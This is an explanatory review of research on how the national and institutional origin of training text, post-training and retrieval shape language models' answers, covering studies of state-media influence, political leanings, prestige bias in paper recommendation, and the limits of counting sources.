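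### Adding up influence by country

An auditor who had influence scores for a set of answers could add them up by origin, using the same labels as in a source audit:

influence share of origin o = [sum over documents of influence × a(o)] / [sum over documents of influence]

influence ratio = influence share / token share

Suppose scholars in Brazil wrote 30% of the training tokens on land reform, but their texts have only 15% of the total influence on answers about the Land Statute. The influence ratio is 0.5, so the average token of Brazilian scholarship contributed half as much as the average token on the topic. Adding more Brazilian texts might then change the answers less than we would expect from the token counts.

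Some documents make an answer less likely and have negative scores. Adding these to the positive scores could make an origin with strong effects in both directions look unimportant, so the auditor should total them separately. Chang et al. and Sindlinger et al. rescale every gradient to the same magnitude so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate. A document's score then no longer reflects its length, so comparing scores with token shares is misleading. Rescaling also favours very short texts. Of the top results for facts in the Wikipedia model, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

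It would also be hard to decide which documents to include. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is typically spread over many passages, and some of these would lie outside the topic slice. Covering the whole corpus would add billions of documents with no origin label. Because texts can repeat the same information, the sum of their individual scores can be far below the effect of removing all of a country's texts at once.

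No published study appears to have totaled the influence of training texts on a model's answers by the country or institution of the scholars who wrote them. The closest precedents group texts in other ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) analyzes which source datasets the influential pretraining documents came from. *How do languages influence each other?* (2023) averages influence scores for each pair of training and test languages, but it covers fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), not pretraining. In one of its tasks, each average covered 2,000 training examples from one language, far fewer than the documents in a pretraining corpus.

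### Comparing political content with political answers

A cheaper alternative is to measure the opinions in a corpus and see whether the model's answers show the same pattern. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three models with different training data. They sampled documents from each corpus and had language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also classified documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration, and calculated a score for each policy:

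stance of the corpus = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

To measure each model's own stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, with 72 versions of each statement and prompt and 30 answers to every version. They then calculated the correlation r between the two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship:

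| Pretraining corpus | Model | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 7B, base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 0.66, not significant |

The left-leaning shares are probably too low, because the classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones on a test set of news articles. Pythia gave many invalid answers, which may explain its weaker result.

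The correlations are high but imprecise, because each is based on only eight policies. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the corpora are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Olmo 3 would probably correlate almost as well with Falcon 2's training data. The analysis therefore can't show that each model follows its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that the relationship is associative and that changing the data might not change the model proportionally. The pattern was already present in the base version of Olmo 3, although other research finds that bias arises in post-training.

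They also describe two narrower studies. In one, Xu and colleagues used Elazar and colleagues' search tool to find documents about issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases, and reported that the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of models. In the other, You and colleagues used keywords to examine political content on specific topics in C4. Showing that the text itself changes a model's stance requires training on different text.

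### State-coordinated news in a Chinese corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to trace a source from a corpus to a model's answers. It concerns government influence on the news and reports six studies, five of which deal with China.

The researchers collected about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles that they had identified as following government scripts, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. In the first study, they looked for this material, which they call state-coordinated media, in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl that includes 189 million Chinese documents. They represented each document by its five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two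 research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

In the Chinese part of CulturaX, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched state-coordinated text. Among documents naming political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. A source can therefore have a much larger share of the documents on one topic than of the whole corpus.

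Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. An audit by web domain would have missed most of the other 2.7 million or so, because the text had spread to other sites. Scholarship also spreads through copies and long quotations, so auditors could use the same method to find passages from Brazilian journals on other websites.

Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber the documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. But that ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from one site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, using a similar amount of source material, the ratio was 12 to 1.

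The second study tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. The team picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of the Chinese corpus, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. But the completions can't show how much of this text the models trained on or whether it affected their opinions.

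### Training a model on scripted news

To test for an effect on opinions, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They used three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in subject, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX that didn't match state-coordinated media, similar in length

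The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained all the copies on the same English instructions and asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from the original model, which had received only the instruction training. If the extra documents had made no difference, GPT-4o should have judged the new model's answer more favourable about half the time.

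After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Waight and colleagues found that ordinary state-controlled news also made the answers more favourable, but by less, and that general web pages had a smaller effect still. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on ordinary state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

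This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause. The three versions started from the same model and differed only in the Chinese documents they were trained on. Because the comparison with other state news held subject and date roughly constant, it suggests that a model picks up how a source presents events as well as which events it covers.

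The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. It may also exaggerate the effect in a commercial model. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. To save computing power, the team also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A commercial model is trained on such articles among hundreds of millions of other documents and then goes through much more extensive post-training.

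The result held when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, with even fewer added parameters, and with Chinese instead of English instructions. The effect also appeared in other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles, and weaker in Korean.

### Asking the same question in two languages

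If Chinese text has the most effect on answers in Chinese, a commercial model should be more favourable to China's government when users write in Chinese. In the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries. The second figure is an average across some questions where most readers chose the Chinese version and others where most chose the English one.

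Language models used as judges chose the Chinese version 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. In the fifth study, the team replaced their own questions with about 950 that users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party on ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern in the answers.

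In these audits, the researchers varied the language of the question but not the training data, so the results show that language affects the answer without identifying which Chinese texts are responsible. People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China for reasons unrelated to state media, and a model would learn those views too. The Llama experiment partly addresses this, since ordinary Chinese web pages had less effect than scripted news, but it can't show how the two kinds of text combine in GPT-4o.

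The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Brazil, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The team asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the local language. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or more critical.

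This is a correlation across countries, which also differ in wealth, in how much text is online in their languages and in how well models write those languages. Waight and colleagues didn't find the same pattern when they asked about the United States and China in these languages. This rules out one alternative explanation, that models are more positive about every government in languages from countries with a controlled press. The results were similar when the team compared local languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

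Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their collection captures only part of the state's influence on the media, and that nobody can observe the same commercial model trained without that influence. They say that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the studies don't measure how much of the difference between Chinese and English answers comes from state media. The models in the main audits are now old, but the team repeated the phrase-completion test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication, and reports on its companion website that the results held.

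The researchers expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a great deal of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and is used mostly in one country. Scholarship on a contested subject is rarely worded so consistently, since scholars are supposed to write their own sentences and often disagree. So 6,400 articles by Brazilian historians could affect a model much less than 6,400 scripted news stories would. A smaller analysis of 41 national vaccination schedules, a subject closer to expert knowledge, suggests that public health bodies can influence models in a similar way, but the researchers didn't retrain a model on health advice.

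### Leaving out a continent

Continued pretraining adds text to a model that has already been trained on a full corpus. To find out what happens when a region's writing is missing from the start, researchers have to train new models. In *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 31 small models from scratch on English-language news from 17 countries. They trained every model on 41.9 billion tokens, so differences in the amount of text can't explain the results.

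Some of the models read news from only one continent. The team tested how well they predicted unseen articles using perplexity, which is calculated from the same average that training lowers:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(token | preceding tokens))

Lower values mean better predictions. These are the results for models trained without any labels showing where the articles came from:

| Trained on news from | African articles | American articles | Asian articles | European articles |
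|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.5 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| America | 15.1 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| Asia | 15.6 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 18.0 |
| Europe | 17.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 9.3 |

Each model did best on articles from its own continent. The model trained on African news did worst on articles from other continents, perhaps because it had fewer distinct articles to learn from. The corpus had about 4 million African documents and 10 million American ones. "Europe" here covers only the United Kingdom and Ireland, and "America" covers only the United States, Canada and Jamaica.

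The team then trained models on text from three of the four continents at a time. Leaving out any continent made predictions worse, both for text from that continent and for a test set drawn from all four. The effect was similar in size for each continent, though usually smallest for America. Because the researchers chose what to remove and kept the total number of tokens the same, this is causal evidence that a region's writing contributes something that writing in the same language from other regions doesn't replace.

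In other models, the researchers put each article's web address, country and continent at the top of the text. This improved predictions when the test articles had the same labels, but it couldn't make up for a continent missing from the training data. The web address alone worked at least as well as all three labels, which suggests that models can infer much of a text's geographic origin from its address. Most developers remove such information before training or never add it.

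The experiments measured prediction and factual knowledge, not opinions. On multiple-choice questions about local news, a model trained with the labels scored 71.1%, about the same as a Llama model of similar size trained on far more text. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether leaving African news out of training changes a model's answers about a disputed event in Africa.

### What an experiment on scholarship would need

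Most of the evidence linking training text to a model's views concerns news and politics. No published experiment appears to have varied the national origin of the scholarship in a corpus and measured how a model's account of a contested subject changed. The experimental designs used for news could be adapted to test this.

An experimenter could start with an open corpus that contains 10 million tokens of Brazilian scholarship on land reform and prepare two altered versions. In one, other writing on land reform would replace the Brazilian texts. In the other, it would replace a random 10 million tokens on the topic, whatever their origin. The second version is necessary because any change to a corpus can alter a model slightly. The experimenter would then train several models on the original and on each altered version, with different random starting points, and compare the probabilities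 they assign to rival claims about the Land Statute:

effect of origin = (change after replacing Brazilian texts) − (change after replacing random texts)

The main difficulty is that a model small enough to train a dozen times may be too small to learn the arguments. The largest model Chang and colleagues trained, with 8 billion parameters, completed only 32.4% of simple factual statements correctly, and it is much harder to learn from text whether a military government meant to redistribute land. If a small model gave the same answers when trained with and without the Brazilian scholarship, it might have learned too little about land reform for the sources to matter.

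## What post-training and retrieval change

Most users work with an assistant rather than a base model. The assistant has gone through post-training and often searches the web before it answers. Post-training and retrieval can amplify, reduce or eliminate the effect of a corpus imbalance on its answers.

### How post-training can change a leaning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Preference optimisation often follows, using pairs of better and worse answers.

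Suppose a base model slightly favours the view that Brazil's military government passed the 1964 Land Statute to head off redistribution. Fine-tuning on confident, one-sided answers could make that preference firm. Fine-tuning on answers that list several interpretations could hide it, though it might still affect which interpretation the model puts first or gives the most space. Fine-tuning on examples written by people who hold the opposite view could override it.

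*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that models express during post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets them. Preference optimisation with widely used datasets changed them little, because the two answers in a pair tended to express similar values. It could override the earlier values when trained on artificial pairs whose answers differed more in the values they expressed. A few thousand fine-tuning examples on land reform might therefore matter more than one would expect from their token count.

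In Olmo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened the political leanings already present in the base model. Ceron and colleagues found that only 2.6% of the fine-tuning examples were left- or right-leaning, compared with 6.0% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. But the fine-tuning set had 6.3 left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one, versus 1.8 in the corpus. On five of the eight issues, the stance was significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining corpora in the study.

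### Seven pairs of base and chat models

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a very different conclusion about attitudes to countries. They compared the base and chat (post-trained) versions of seven open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

Researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably, allowing only A or B as an answer. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, reversed the order of the countries, and ran every version in English, French and Chinese.

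Instead of reading what the models wrote, Bladon and Bent measured the probability of each answer and calculated the log-odds:

log-odds in China's favour = ln P(answer favouring China) − ln P(answer favouring the other country)

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally probable. At +1, the answer favouring China is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and at +3 it is about 20 times as probable. At negative scores, the answer favouring the other country is more probable by the same factors.

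A model that favours China should choose China when asked who acted more justifiably, and the other country when asked who acted less justifiably. A model that merely tends to pick the letter A won't switch. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 scenarios in which the choice switched in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. With a threshold of 50%, 75 of the 79 scenarios passed, and the effects had the same direction.

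These are the scores for English prompts. The figures marked "about" follow from the study's other results:

| Model | Maker | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI, China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
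| Gemma 4 | Google, United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | about −0.73 | −2.77 | about −2.04 |

Bladon and Bent describe every base model except GLM 4 as near neutral. That description is generous for a score of −0.73, which means odds of about 2 to 1 against China, but it fits Qwen, whose base score did not differ significantly from zero. After post-training, Qwen's odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

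Qwen's preference also persisted in further tests. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible only reduced it from +3.09 to +1.37 on the "more justifiably" question. Among invented countries, the chat model favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, so the preference doesn't depend only on what the model has learned about China's conduct.

The evidence that post-training moves models towards their makers' countries is weaker. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the expected direction. If each direction were a coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur 16 times in 128 (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032, but it includes two pairs whose base scores are hard to trust, GLM 4 and Mistral. The same test on the other five pairs gives p ≈ 0.17.

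The test also counts any move against China as a move towards a Western maker. Mistral's chat model fits this rule, yet it scored −1.46 on France when prompted in English. With French prompts, that score rose to +0.45, the clearest effect of language in the study. Chinese prompts made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but Qwen's score fell to +1.92. On average, switching to Chinese did not raise the chat models' scores significantly more than the base models'.

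### What the probe can miss

A forced choice works only if the model is likely to answer "A" or "B". Most of the base models put at least 99% of their probability on these two letters, but Mistral's put only 0.04% on them, so its score reflects a tiny share of its likely responses. Mistral's chat model put 9% on them in English and 60% in French, so the difference between its scores in the two languages is also hard to interpret.

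GLM 4's base model is also unusual in that it had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training weakened these preferences. Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on instruction-style data, but they could not check this.

Answer formats also caused errors. GLM's chat model almost always starts a new line before it answers, and Yi's often starts with a bracket. Until the researchers allowed for this, Yi appeared to have moved towards China rather than away from it. When they let all seven chat models explain their reasoning before choosing, six of the seven scores kept the same sign, but the sizes changed a lot. Qwen's fell to +0.84, while GLM's went from −0.10 to −2.47.

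A base model with a neutral score may also have learned something that doesn't yet affect its answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked inside models for traces of several other biases, including the tendency to agree with the user. The traces were weak in the base models, and post-training made them three to five times as strong. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might have made an existing preference visible instead of creating it, although they think the Qwen result suggests that post-training created it.

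Post-training can also influence base models. According to the same study of sycophancy, Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Comparing Qwen's base and chat models therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of human writing on the web from that of Alibaba's training choices.

Larger models may behave differently from the small ones in the experiment. A language model translated the scenarios, and their symmetrical format excluded subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest. The study also can't show which step of post-training caused the changes or whether any company intended them.

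### Whether the findings conflict

Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 seems to point the other way. Extra pretraining on state-scripted news still made the model's answers more favourable to China's government after every version had received the same instruction training. But the two teams measured different effects:

effect of the corpus = answers after training on the changed corpus − answers after training on the original corpus, with the same post-training

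effect of post-training = answers of the chat model − answers of the base model, with the same corpus

Both effects can be large in the same model. Here is an invented example, again in log-odds:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Corpus with added state media | +0.1 | +1.5 |

Comparing the two chat models, as Waight and colleagues did, gives a corpus effect of 1.0. Comparing base and chat models in the second row, as Bladon and Bent did, gives a post-training effect of 1.4. Both base models look neutral, even though the difference between their corpora strongly affects the chat models.

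The measurements are compatible, but the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* overstates the finding. Post-training can't explain why the Llama versions answered differently, because they all had the same post-training. The Llama experiment also doesn't show that Qwen's preference came from its corpus. Alibaba pretrained Qwen on a lot of Chinese text, yet the base model showed no preference for China on this probe.

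The questions differed too. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese politics, which state media discuss constantly, while Bladon and Bent asked who was in the right in hypothetical incidents. Training on a corpus could lead a model to describe the Communist Party favourably without leading it to side with China in a dispute over airspace.

It's also unclear how much of a corpus's influence survives a large company's more extensive post-training. Some apparently does, since Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that GPT-5.5 still gives more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less open media. Waight and colleagues separately found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, but the two models differed in both corpus and post-training.

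To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, researchers would need to vary both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did part of this for 32 cognitive biases. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data. If the biases had come from the instructions, models with the same instructions should have resembled each other most. Instead, the biases came mainly from pretraining. The same exchange could test leanings on land reform, using two base models that differ only in how much Brazilian scholarship they trained on.

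### When the retrieved sources are state media

Retrieval can change a model's answer without changing the model. Li and colleagues tested this with WorldStateMedia, their collection of state media articles from web corpora. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in English and the claimants' languages. Before each answer, the system retrieved the articles whose embeddings were most similar to the question's.

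In one setup, a question about Crimea in Russian retrieved only Russian state media, and one in Ukrainian retrieved only Ukrainian state media. In another, every question could retrieve articles from all the countries claiming the territory. The researchers tested each setup with articles in the countries' own languages and with the English articles that state outlets publish for foreign readers.

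They measured how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory. They then compared questions in the controlling country's language with questions in the other claimants' languages:

gap = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other languages) / agreement in the other languages

The gap is how much more often a model agreed with Wikipedia in the controlling country's language than in the others, so rates of 80% and 40% would give a gap of 100%. It exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 and Command-R when retrieval for each question was limited to its own country's English articles. Articles in the countries' own languages had less effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles, which are written for foreigners, may be more one-sided and that models may adopt claims in English more readily, but they did not separate these explanations.

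Pooling the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap for every model, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia had an advantage because it was also the standard for a correct answer. Balancing sources can therefore make a model treat users more equally without making it more accurate.

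The experiment shows what happens when a system retrieves state media, but not how often ordinary search tools do so, because the researchers gave the system nothing else to retrieve. The models are also old, and Li and colleagues leave testing newer ones to later work. The main lesson for scholarship is that the language of a question may affect the answer. If a question in Portuguese retrieves mostly Brazilian articles and the same question in English retrieves mostly American ones, users could get different accounts of land reform from the same model and corpus.

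### Prestige among the search results

After a search tool finds papers, the model still has to choose which ones to recommend. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prestige affects this choice. The researchers gave eight models 250 research questions in computer science and supplied ten papers to choose from for each, so the models did no searching. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count and authors, including each author's affiliation and h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

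The team then swapped this information between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for a small Llama model. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because models at default settings can give different answers to the same prompt.

The shares of recommendations show the direction of the effect more clearly:

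| Real standing of the paper | Share of the list | Recommended with real details | Recommended with exchanged details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

With the real details, top papers' share of recommendations was far larger than their share of the list. After the exchange, the two shares were close for each group. The top papers had evidently benefited from their labels as well as their content.

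Making ordinary papers look prestigious had much less effect. When the team gave middle-ranking papers well-known venues, higher citation counts and elite affiliations, the models chose them 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Prestige affects recommendations, but the newer commercial models do not simply pick the most prestigious paper.

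A pilot with three small models measured the influence of each detail separately. Venue had the largest weight (0.35 out of 1), and institutional affiliation had almost none (0.03) after controlling for the other details. If this holds outside computer science, a Brazilian university's name may do little harm to an article on land reform, while publication in a Portuguese-language journal little known abroad could do much more. An auditor who changed only the affiliations would miss that disadvantage.

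Telling the models to judge papers only by their abstracts reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. It cut mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%. An auditor who relied on the explanations would therefore overestimate how well the instruction worked. A milder instruction to ignore fame and citation counts slightly increased the rate of changed recommendations in the three commercial models as a group.

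*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) offers a way to test more subjects and a more direct sign of origin. Its benchmark attaches citations from 480 venues, in four grades of prestige, to claims in science, medicine, law and general knowledge. The invented citations take their authors' surnames from a list sorted by country. An auditor could use the same design to test whether a model treats a claim about land reform as more or less credible when the cited author's surname is Brazilian rather than English, though a surname is a poor guide to where someone works.

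Evidence from real use suggests the opposite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared authors' citations before and after they began using language models with those of authors who did not use them. Users then cited more books and more recent work, and the works they cited had slightly less citation impact. The study also found a similar shift towards books and less-cited work in what people read after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

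These results don't rule out a bias towards prestige. A search tool may find little-known papers that an author would otherwise have missed, even if the model ranks them below famous ones, and the author still decides what to cite. Less-cited work can come from the same countries as famous work, so a wider range of citations doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of countries.

### What to test besides the corpus

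An auditor who wants to explain a model's answers should start with the post-training data, if the developer has released it. It is small enough to search thoroughly, and the auditor can label who wrote the examples on a topic, including any that another model generated. The auditor should then put the same questions to the base model, each intermediate version and the finished assistant, in several languages. This should include measuring probabilities where possible and also collecting written answers, because the two methods gave quite different results for Qwen and GLM.

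For a system with search, the auditor should run each question with search on and off, and save every document the system retrieves. This makes it possible to separate what the search engine finds from what the model selects:

(cited share / baseline share) = (retrieved share / baseline share) × (cited share / retrieved share)

Suppose scholars in Brazil wrote 40% of the published work on land reform but only 20% of the documents the system retrieves and 10% of those it cites. The representation ratio is 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5, because the search engine and the model each halve Brazil's share. To find out why the model cites fewer of the Brazilian articles, the auditor could swap venues, affiliations and languages between articles, one at a time. The auditor should also repeat some prompts unchanged to measure how much the citations normally vary, because only larger changes are evidence that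 origin matters.

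## What source counts cannot show

Better data would reduce many of an audit's errors, such as those from missing labels or a poor choice of what to count, but other limits would remain even if an auditor knew where every document came from and how often the model trained on it. An origin label doesn't record what an author argues or how far the argument has spread, and a count can't be used to determine what share a country or community ought to have.

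### Scholars from one place disagree

Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, had a long dispute with other African philosophers over what African philosophy is. Many of them wrote about the world view of a particular people, such as the Yoruba conception of the human being. He called this ethnophilosophy and rejected its assumption that everyone in a small society thinks alike, which he named the "unanimist illusion". His critics called him a Western stooge, according to *The African intellectual*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*. A source audit by region would put Hountondji and the colleagues he attacked in the same category.

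A corpus can match its baseline and still leave out one side of an argument. Suppose African scholars wrote 100 works on ethnophilosophy, 60 defending it and 40 attacking it, and scholars elsewhere wrote another 100. If a corpus contains 50 works from each group, but all 50 African ones defend ethnophilosophy, Africa's representation ratio is 1 even though the corpus contains none of the African works attacking it. *What is African in Africa(n) Studies?* (2014) describes identity as giving scholars options without determining their views.

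Source counts also don't show which readers a work was written for. In *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans*, Hountondji (2008) argues that African researchers too often choose subjects that interest Western readers, publish in journals outside Africa, and write in European languages that most people in their own countries can't read. He calls such research "extraverted", though he acknowledges that conditions have improved. His essay first appeared in a Portuguese journal and discusses an African studies institute in Germany, but an audit by workplace would credit it to Benin. Africa's share of a corpus could rise entirely through work for foreign readers, with no more attention to the questions that African societies want answered.

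### Writing about a community and writing by it

"African history" usually means the history of Africa, whoever writes it. Hountondji noticed the same ambiguity in "African philosophy" when he read Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary who thought Europeans had to set out Bantu philosophy because the Bantu could not do so themselves. Hountondji defines African philosophy as the philosophy that Africans write. His definition excludes Tempels and includes work by Africans on Descartes or mathematical logic, which a search for "African philosophy" could easily miss. He doesn't claim that work is better because Africans wrote it.

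Even a correct list of authors can hide who shaped the research. The historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni argues that African scholars have long supplied raw data that others in Europe and North America turn into theory. If two Kenyan researchers carry out a survey that two British colleagues designed, fractional counting gives Kenya half the credit for the resulting article, no matter who chose the question and interpreted the answers.

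Some text imitates a community without coming from it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. A classifier trained on tweets identified it in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, 0.18% in a sample of the less heavily filtered RedPajama-v2, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text which the team used for comparison. The team concludes that the language is heavily underrepresented relative to the US population. Some of that gap must predate the corpora, because people speak this variety more than they write it.

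Three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Higher probabilities did not indicate greater accuracy, and even the tiny shares of African American Language that the classifier reported may be too high.

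Of the C4 texts that did have these features, the readers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. About 70% of that group didn't seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts and posts from companies' social media accounts. These judgements are fallible, since readers in earlier research thought that 21% of human-written texts in the language were unnatural or probably not human.

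The readers agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker wrote each text (Cohen's kappa 0.62). They also rated 28.9% of the texts as inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% as stereotyping. Those percentages are much weaker evidence because agreement on these questions was close to chance (0.19 and −0.02). About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier selected overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Many lyrics are by native speakers, but they are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

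Paper mills, companies that sell fabricated articles, could raise a country's source count without adding any research from that country. The country label on such an article might still be correct, since the buyer may really work at the university it names.

### How far an idea travels

Hountondji's book on African philosophy was published in French in Paris in 1977 and in English by Indiana University Press in 1983, and it won an American prize the next year. Many people have since encountered its opening definition of African philosophy as "a set of texts" through reviews, lectures and rebuttals. A count of original works would record the book as one work in two editions and give it the same weight as any other book of that length, even one that nobody had quoted.

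An auditor can search for quotations and translations, as researchers did when they found scripted Chinese news on unofficial websites, but paraphrases are harder to trace. Hountondji admires German research on Africa because its authors debate mainly with one another in German, and foreign scholars translate whatever they find important. An English-only corpus would therefore contain that debate mostly second-hand.

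A population's size and wealth are also poor predictors of how well a model handles its language. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tested two model families from 2022, OPT and BLOOM. The largest versions they tested had about 3 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports and grouped them into sets of about 3,900 words. Each set had one tweet for each of 250 common words, which kept the subjects similar from place to place.

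They then measured each model's perplexity on these sets. The table gives each country's average in standard deviations from the overall mean, so negative numbers indicate better predictions:

| Country | OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | BLOOM, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
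| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

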